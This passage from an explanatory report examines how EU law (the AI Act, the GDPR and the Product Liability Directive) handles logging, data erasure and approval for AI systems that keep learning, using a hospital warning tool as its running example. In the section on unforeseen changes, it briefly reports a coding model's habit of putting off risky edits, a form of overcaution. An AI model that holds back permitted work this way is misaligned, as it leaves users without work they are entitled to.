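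The supplier should therefore record the erasure as a change to the training data. The entry can state the date, the number of records removed, the data files affected and the test results before and after. It should not contain the patient's name or readings, because that would preserve the data the patient wanted erased.

Even the weights of a large language model may contain personal data, because such models can sometimes repeat passages from their training text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, which authorities must judge case by case.

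Retraining such a model from scratch without the person's data removes their influence completely but is expensive. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If there are 20 parts and a person's data are in one of them, the developer retrains only that part's model. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Ten requests from people whose data are spread at random would affect about eight of the 20 parts. Each model also learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy.

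Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights to suppress what the model learned from certain data. They performed poorly in tests published in 2024:

- In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues tried eight methods on models with seven billion parameters, asking them to forget news articles or Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage, meaning that the model's behaviour revealed which texts had been in its training data. The methods also coped badly with a series of requests.
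- In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compressed models after removal by storing each weight in only four bits. For methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average before compression and 83% after it.

Newer methods may do better. But a change record is weak evidence that a provider removed someone's data unless it names the method and gives the results of an attempt to recover the data. The record also needs ordinary performance tests, because these methods can damage unrelated abilities. A removal that the provider had not planned could be a substantial modification if it affected compliance.

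Keeping the earlier weights creates a conflict that better methods can't resolve. If a hiring model judged 5,000 applicants before the provider removed one person's data, the provider needs the old weights to replay those decisions. If the old weights contain that person's data, archiving them leaves the erasure incomplete. The provider could take the old version out of use, restrict access to the archived copy and rely on the exception for legal claims. That is reasonable if an applicant has already complained, but much less so if the provider only fears that one might sue someday.

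### Why a maker may want longer records

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, member states must adopt it into national law by the same date.

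The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* lists the effect of a product's ability to keep learning among the factors a court must consider when deciding whether the product is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software under their control. The supplier of the warning tool would therefore need evidence about the version of 3 March, because proving that the version it sold in 2028 caught 85% of deteriorating patients would help it little.

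Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that the patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the log, the coefficients and the change record. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for confidential information.

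The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. This presumption was already in the draft that National Law Review described at the committee stage, and it survived into Article 10 of the directive. The article contains other presumptions that could help the patient:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires.
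- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. The example of missing logging functions gives Article 12 of the AI Act practical effect in court, because a court would start by presuming that a tool built without a log was defective.

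The outcome is less clear if the tool had a log and the supplier deleted it after six months. The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the supplier could argue it had nothing to hand over. That argument should succeed if the deletion was lawful and routine and the supplier didn't know about the claim. But the supplier would also have lost its own defence. If the patient produced figures showing that 74 of every 100 people with those readings deteriorated in the spring, the supplier could no longer show that only 68 of 100 did when the tool made its calculation in March.

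The time limits for compensation claims are also much longer than six months. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear and the person could not sue within those ten years.

| Event or limit | Date in the example |
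|---|---|
| The supplier may delete the March log | 3 September 2029 |
| The patient learns of the injury, the defect and the supplier's role | November 2029 |
| The three-year period ends | November 2032 |
| The ten-year limit expires | September 2038 |
| The 25-year limit for slow-appearing injuries expires | September 2053 |

The ten years can also start again, because under the preamble a product counts as newly placed on the market when continuous learning leads to a substantial modification. If the tool fell below its assessed minimum sensitivity in 2031 and the supplier released that version anyway, claims about it might remain possible until 2041. The supplier would need the test results to show whether and when the tool fell below that minimum.

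Keeping everything until 2053 would be hard to reconcile with storage limitation, so it would be better to set a separate period for each type of record. The supplier could keep the coefficients, test totals and change records for at least ten years, since they need not identify anyone. It could keep log entries under patient numbers for a few years, based on when claims usually arrive, and hold an entry longer only if someone complains. Training data would need the shortest period because they contain the most personal information and cover the most people.

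This division works less well for AI agents, whose logs are often full of emails, CVs and other personal text. Mahale proposes keeping agents' records for ten years and acknowledges that this raises a storage limitation question, but does not try to answer it.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain the main elements of a decision about them and the part an Annex III system played in it. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

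Annex III includes hiring tools. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes such a tool in five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and the job description, converts it into numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. Recruiters then make the final decision.

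Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiters read only the 20 applications that the tool ranks highest. An applicant ranked 34th asks for an explanation. The employer would have to say that the ranking determined whose applications the recruiters read. It might add that the applicant seemed to have two years of experience when the job required five. If the tool had misread "2019–2024" as "2019–2021", the employer could discover the mistake only if someone had kept the extracted data. Running the CV through a newer version of the tool might give the right dates and a rank of 12th, which would not explain the rejection.

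Article 86 does not require the employer to explain how the software calculated the score, as Mahale accepts. The duty also falls on the employer, not on the company that built the tool. Punzi and colleagues warn that when a tool contains another company's general-purpose model, even the tool's provider may lack the technical information it needs. The employer would then have less to tell the applicant.

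The article sets no deadline for requests, so an applicant could ask after eight months, when the employer has already been free to delete the log for two months.

### The gap before the logging duty

The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the logging duty for hiring tools starts only in December 2027, so for now the employer may not have had to keep a log. Lawmakers also postponed the deployer's duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them. An applicant rejected in October 2026 might therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used.

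Sources disagree on whether anyone can use the right yet. Mahale treats it as fully in force, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties its practical reach to the postponed timetable for high-risk systems. Mahale's reading fits the dates in Article 113, which postpones specific sections but not Article 86.

But Article 111(2), which exempts systems already on the market, supports the other view. The exemption applies to "operators", which include deployers, and covers the whole regulation except the prohibited practices. Every hiring tool in use today went on the market before December 2027, so an employer could argue that Article 86 does not yet bind it. This argument fits the wording better, although it would leave the Article 86 right with almost no effect for sixteen months. No court seems to have ruled on it.

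The rejected applicant may do better under the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a February 2025 credit-scoring case that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. An applicant ranked 34th could argue that the software alone rejected them, because no recruiter read their application. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

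The hospital's patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86 even after 2028, because Annex III covers emergency triage but not the monitoring of patients already on a ward. If the hospital also used the tool for triage, the supplier would still follow the conformity procedure for medical devices, according to the preamble to the European Union regulation. Annex III would still cover the tool, so emergency patients would have that right.

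Even then, the patient of 3 March would have to identify a decision. The tool raised no alert, and staff may never have considered the score and chosen not to act. The patient could argue that the hospital had decided to leave everyone below 0.70 to routine checks, but that was a general policy and not clearly a decision about one person. Someone the tool had placed at the back of an emergency queue would have a much clearer case.

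## Arguments over whether the law can handle systems that keep changing

A longer retention period could have saved the log entry of 3 March, but some critics question something more basic, whether a law built around an assessment can handle a system that keeps changing afterwards.

### The sceptical argument

Critics usually make this case in parts. Put together, it rests on four claims:

- Approval attaches to a system as an assessor found it at one time.
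- Nobody assessed the states that the system reached later.
- A change plan covers only changes that someone foresaw.
- Logs record events in categories that the provider chose at the start.

If all of these are true, the approval and the records gradually stop describing the system in use. By November, the hospital's tool could have a valid certificate, an authorised plan and an unbroken log, yet behave quite differently from the tool the assessor tested.

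The argument is hard to dismiss because very small changes can matter. Suppose the tool is a logistic regression, which multiplies each reading by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.68 corresponds to a sum of 0.754, and a score of 0.70 to a sum of 0.847. Suppose the tool uses 30 readings, each expressed in standard deviations from the average patient, and this patient's readings are on average 0.8 away from zero. Moving every coefficient by 0.004 in the direction that raises the score is enough to take it from 0.68 to 0.70 and trigger an alert. An engineer reviewing the change record would see 30 adjustments in the third decimal place and probably consider them unimportant.

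### Why locking the system doesn't solve the problem

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argued that the obvious remedy, forbidding the system to change, does not address the real problem. The essay, published in *Science* eight months after the FDA's first discussion paper on change plans, begins with the choice regulators seemed to face between authorising only the version a company submitted and permitting an algorithm that can learn.

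They argue that neither this distinction nor the FDA's proposal addressed the three central risks of medical AI. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, for example when a new treatment makes a high fever less dangerous. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, such as the arrival of older patients. Model instability generally means that small differences in the data produce large differences in the output.

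Covariate shift can take a locked tool below its assessed minimum. Suppose the hospital's tool never refits itself and catches 87% of deteriorating patients under 75 but only 77% of older ones. If a fifth of deteriorating patients are older, its overall sensitivity is 85%. The hospital then opens a geriatric ward, and older patients come to make up three fifths of those who deteriorate. Overall sensitivity falls to 81%, below the documented floor of 82%, but the change record is empty because the tool has not changed and performs as before in each age group.

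The example broadens the sceptical argument but weakens the case for a ban on learning. An assessor tests a tool on particular patients, and the result can go out of date when either the tool or the patients change. Babic and colleagues therefore proposed continuous, cooperative monitoring of how systems work in different and changing environments. They also warned that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates" can cause large and costly mistakes, as quoted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*.

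### Approving a range of behaviour

Approval can cover a range of states. An inspector can approve a lift for any load up to 600 kg without testing every possible group of passengers, because a lift that holds 600 kg will also hold 400. Limits on the coefficients of the hospital's tool would work the same way, because the supplier could calculate in advance how the worst permitted version would perform.

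This resolves the sceptic's objection for a simple regression but not for a large neural network, because nobody can identify the network's worst permitted version with comparable certainty. The supplier could instead pair the network with a fixed rule. For example, a separate program could call a nurse whenever a patient's heart rate exceeded 130, whatever score the network gave. The assessor would need to test that program only once, and the network could go on learning.

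A limit of this kind guarantees only a minimum. The March patient had a heart rate of 112, so the rule would not have helped, and the patient's care would still have depended on a version that no assessor had seen. The limits would not explain the 0.68 either. An investigator could confirm that the March coefficients were within their permitted range only if someone had saved those coefficients.

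### Monitoring after release

The AI Act requires providers to keep assessing a system after it goes on sale by monitoring its performance throughout its lifetime. This covers much of what Babic and colleagues wanted. How well it answers the sceptic's objection depends on how many people a change affects.

Suppose the tool scores 1,000 patients in a month and the scores add up to 50, so it predicts 50 deteriorations. If every patient's real risk has risen by half, about 75 will deteriorate. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 14, so the supplier should notice within a month.

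Suppose the risk has risen by half only for one group, such as kidney patients. There are 50 of them each month, and their scores add up to 2.5 expected deteriorations, but the true expected number is now 3.75. A month with four cases instead of two or three would not be unusual. It would take about 20 months of data to show the difference as clearly as one month showed the general rise. By then the tool would have refitted itself about 600 times, and the result would be an average over all those versions.

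Monitoring therefore works well for changes that affect most patients but poorly for those confined to a small group. It can also come too late to help an individual patient. Even if the supplier had discovered in April that the tool was underrating everyone, the patient on 3 March would already have gone without an alert.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers only foreseen changes, almost by definition, but the law still regulates the others. Under the AI Act, an unforeseen change that affects compliance is a substantial modification, and the system needs a new assessment. A narrow plan therefore leads to more new assessments, and a plan that is too broad is the greater danger.

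Another question is whether the provider has to foresee the change itself or only the risk. Schnurr points to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. The test in the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether a software update opens new routes of attack, makes new attacks possible, or alters the likelihood or impact of known risks. The company doesn't need to have predicted the update, as long as its original risk assessment covered the dangers the update brings. Schnurr recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds, because the guidance deals only with cybersecurity.

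The method suits the hospital's tool well. Although nobody could have predicted the coefficients of 3 March, any competent supplier could predict that a refit might make the tool underrate older patients, and could test for that. The method suits Cursor's coding model less well, because few people would have listed the model's habit of putting off risky edits as a risk before monitoring revealed it.

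The rule on substantial modification works only if someone notices the change. If another company recalibrates the surgical risk system that feeds the ward alarm, or the hospital changes its definition of deterioration, the alarm's supplier may not know there is anything to assess. The sceptic is therefore largely right about changes that start outside the system.

### Events that nobody chose to log

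A provider can revise its list of events to log, and the draft European logging standard has a clause on reassessing the list continually. This works well for future events. If the supplier discovers in May that the tool underrates patients who take beta blockers, which slow the heart, it can start logging each patient's medication.

Adding a new category to a log does not fill in earlier entries, but investigators can often recover the missing information from other records. If the log for March contains the raw readings and a patient number, an investigator can match the readings with the medication listed in the patient's file. If it contains only the supplier's own categories, such as "alert" and "no alert", the investigator has little to match. A log of raw inputs and outputs therefore stays useful longer than a log of classified events, although it contains more personal data.

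Record-keeping is harder for AI agents. An agent might read a web page, act on it and keep no copy. If the page's owner later rewrites it, no other file will show what the agent read.

### Where the sceptical argument succeeds

The objections work for some kinds of change and not for others:

| Kind of change | Does the argument succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The maker releases a new version every few months | No | The maker can test and store each version first |
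| The maker retrains the model on a schedule | Mostly not | The same tests work if they use enough cases and the original baseline |
| A simple model refits itself within set limits | In part | The limits protect patients, but an individual score can't be explained unless someone keeps the coefficients |
| A large network learns from its users every few hours | Largely | Tests cover the failures that someone thought of, and nobody can calculate the worst case |
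| Patients change around a locked system | Yes, without monitoring | The change record is empty |
| Another company's system alters the inputs | Yes, unless someone tracks the link | The affected supplier may not know about the change |
| An agent acts on notes it has saved | Largely | One sentence can alter its behaviour in ways that no test covered |

Whether a system learns during use is at best a rough guide to how hard it is to regulate. A regression that refits itself every night can be easier to regulate than an alarm with a fixed algorithm that takes its inputs from three other companies.

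### Critics of complexity and defenders of the present rules

In a September 2026 article, Raposo argued that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act left design faults in place. The article does not discuss systems that keep learning. One fault is that the standards are meant to apply to sectors as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, so a standard that works in one may be almost meaningless in another. A company that can't comply today because a standard is missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

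Raposo also argues that complicated and uncertain rules do not necessarily protect people's rights. They can lead to inconsistent application and favour companies with the lawyers, money and time to comply. This objection also applies to answering the sceptical argument with more duties. A duty to keep every past state of a large model, for example, could drive a small company out of the market.

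Schnurr takes a middle position. He wants clearer criteria for substantial modification, and he wants definitions to match across EU laws so that companies don't have to assess the same update twice under different tests.

Regulators mostly defend advance approval by adding other checks to it. The FDA's change plans, for instance, combine it with tests of each change and monitoring afterwards. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) calls its approach "life-cycle oriented". It wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system, but says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

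Some manufacturers are also comfortable with strict limits for now. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe EASA's position as "technologically neutral but pragmatically conservative". They say EASA's limits on safety-critical uses reflect a current consensus that machine learning must first prove more reliable. Their employers are used to long certification projects, so the same limits might seem much more burdensome to a small software company.

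### The aviation approach: no learning during use

Aviation guidance comes closest to excluding adaptive systems. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval, but not models that learn in operation. The paper is guidance, not a legal ban, but a company that wanted to certify an aircraft system that learns in flight would have no agreed way to do so.

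Besides requiring the model to be frozen, EASA limits which components can use machine learning. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A for those whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. EASA will initially not accept machine learning in components at level A or B. If the model learned from unlabeled data, EASA will accept it only at level D.

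Record-keeping is demanding even though the model stays the same. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer should document the whole process, from raw data through training runs to finished model, so that an engineer can trace how each version was made. The developer must also document any conversion of the model between the training computers and the aircraft, and show that the conversion does not make the model worse. If the hardware or software on board changes, the developer has to analyse the impact and decide which assurance work to repeat.

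EASA's concept paper also covers recording data in operation, both to monitor safety continuously and to investigate accidents. Accident investigation goes further than Article 12 of the AI Act, whose three purposes do not expressly include reconstructing a single event.

Before training, the developer must define the conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the hospital's tool, these might be adults on general wards with heart rates between 30 and 200. Software could then record every case outside those ranges, which is an easy way to catch some changes in the patients. It would not catch the effect of the geriatric ward, because each new patient would be within the ranges and only the mix of patients would change.

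The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI, and its first approvals will be for models that nobody updates after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case involving a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. It then agreed with the FAA on what would count as proof of compliance.

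Freezing a network makes an accident much easier to investigate. If 200 aircraft carry the same frozen network, the manufacturer needs to keep only one copy of it. If each aircraft updated its own network every night, the fleet would produce 73,000 versions a year, and investigators would need the one that was running when the accident happened.

### Whether aviation is about to change course

EASA has proposed a new version, Issue 03, and opened it for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It would add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention learning in operation.

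Adding reinforcement learning to Issue 02 would not by itself lift the exclusion of learning during live use. A model trained this way learns by trial and error from rewards, but it can do all of this in a simulator, and the developer can freeze the result before the first flight. Cursor uses reinforcement learning on live users, which Issue 02 excludes.

Binding rules lag behind the guidance. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March but EASA had not yet published its responses. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

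EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and data drift after deployment, even if the model is frozen. This fits the argument by Babic and colleagues that drift is a danger for both locked and adaptive systems.

### What the alternatives would require and cost

Lawmakers who found the sceptical argument convincing could also choose a less drastic rule than aviation's.

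The supplier of the hospital's tool could change it only through versioned releases, testing and installing a new version every three months. It would have to keep four sets of coefficients a year with their training data and test results, and the log would have to show which version produced each score. Release dates alone would not identify the version, because two versions can be in use on the same day. Schnurr notes that AI companies often send randomly chosen users to a new version while the rest stay on the old one.

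The drawback is that the tool is always somewhat out of date. In the Perth simulation of emergency admissions, a model retrained every week forecast bed numbers far more accurately than one that was never updated. A supplier could run a similar simulation to measure how much accuracy it would lose with quarterly releases. The rule would also need a minimum standard of testing, because even Cursor's coding model, which can change every few hours, is released in versions.

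An outside body could reassess the tool at fixed intervals. The supplier would have to present the current version, its results on the original test and a list of changes since the last assessment. How well this protects patients depends on the interval. Suppose sensitivity starts at 85% and falls by 0.3 percentage points a month, and 50 patients deteriorate each month. With yearly assessments, the tool would spend two months below its floor of 82%, and over those months it would miss less than one more patient than a tool that stayed at the floor. With an assessment every three years, it would spend 26 months below the floor and miss about 53 more patients.

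Assessors are in short supply, which makes frequent visits difficult. Raposo points out that few bodies can assess a product under both the AI Act and other EU laws. If Europe had 1,000 such products and each visit took an expert team two weeks, yearly visits would keep more than 40 teams busy all year.

If approval were tied to performance data, the tool could lose its approval, or return to an earlier version, whenever its results fell too low. To apply this rule fairly, the supplier would have to record every score, including those that raised no alert, along with the patient's outcome, the treatment staff gave and the groups the patient belonged to. This rule would require collecting more personal data than any of the others.

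False alarms would also be common. If approval lapsed after any month with results so poor that a sound tool would produce them only 2.5% of the time, a sound tool would have a 26% chance of losing its approval at least once in a year. Testing 32 hospitals separately would produce nearly ten wrongful suspensions a year, and each could leave a ward without warnings. A more lenient limit would cause fewer wrongful suspensions but keep bad versions in use for longer.

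Regulators could try such a rule in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company tests an AI system under supervision for a limited time. The AI Act requires each member state to have one, and the 2026 amendments moved the deadline to August 2027. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. Participants that follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm.

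The table compares these rules with aviation's, using the hospital's tool as the example. The third column gives the minimum number of versions the supplier would have to keep to satisfy each rule.

| Rule | Main records | Versions kept per year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned releases only | Training data and tests for each release; the version behind each score | 4 | The tool lags behind its patients |
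| Periodic reassessment | The current version, its test results and a list of changes | 1 | Assessors' time, and decline between visits |
| Approval tied to performance data | Every score, outcome and treatment, by patient group | 0 | Privacy and wrongful suspensions |
| No learning during use | The full history of one model and the conditions it was built for | 1, until the next approval | No local adaptation, and a new approval for a retrained model |

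Approval tied to performance data would do the most to keep a bad version out of use, but the supplier could comply and still overwrite the coefficients every night. The hospital could then have a well-monitored tool but lack the evidence to explain the 0.68, unless lawmakers also required the supplier to keep each version.
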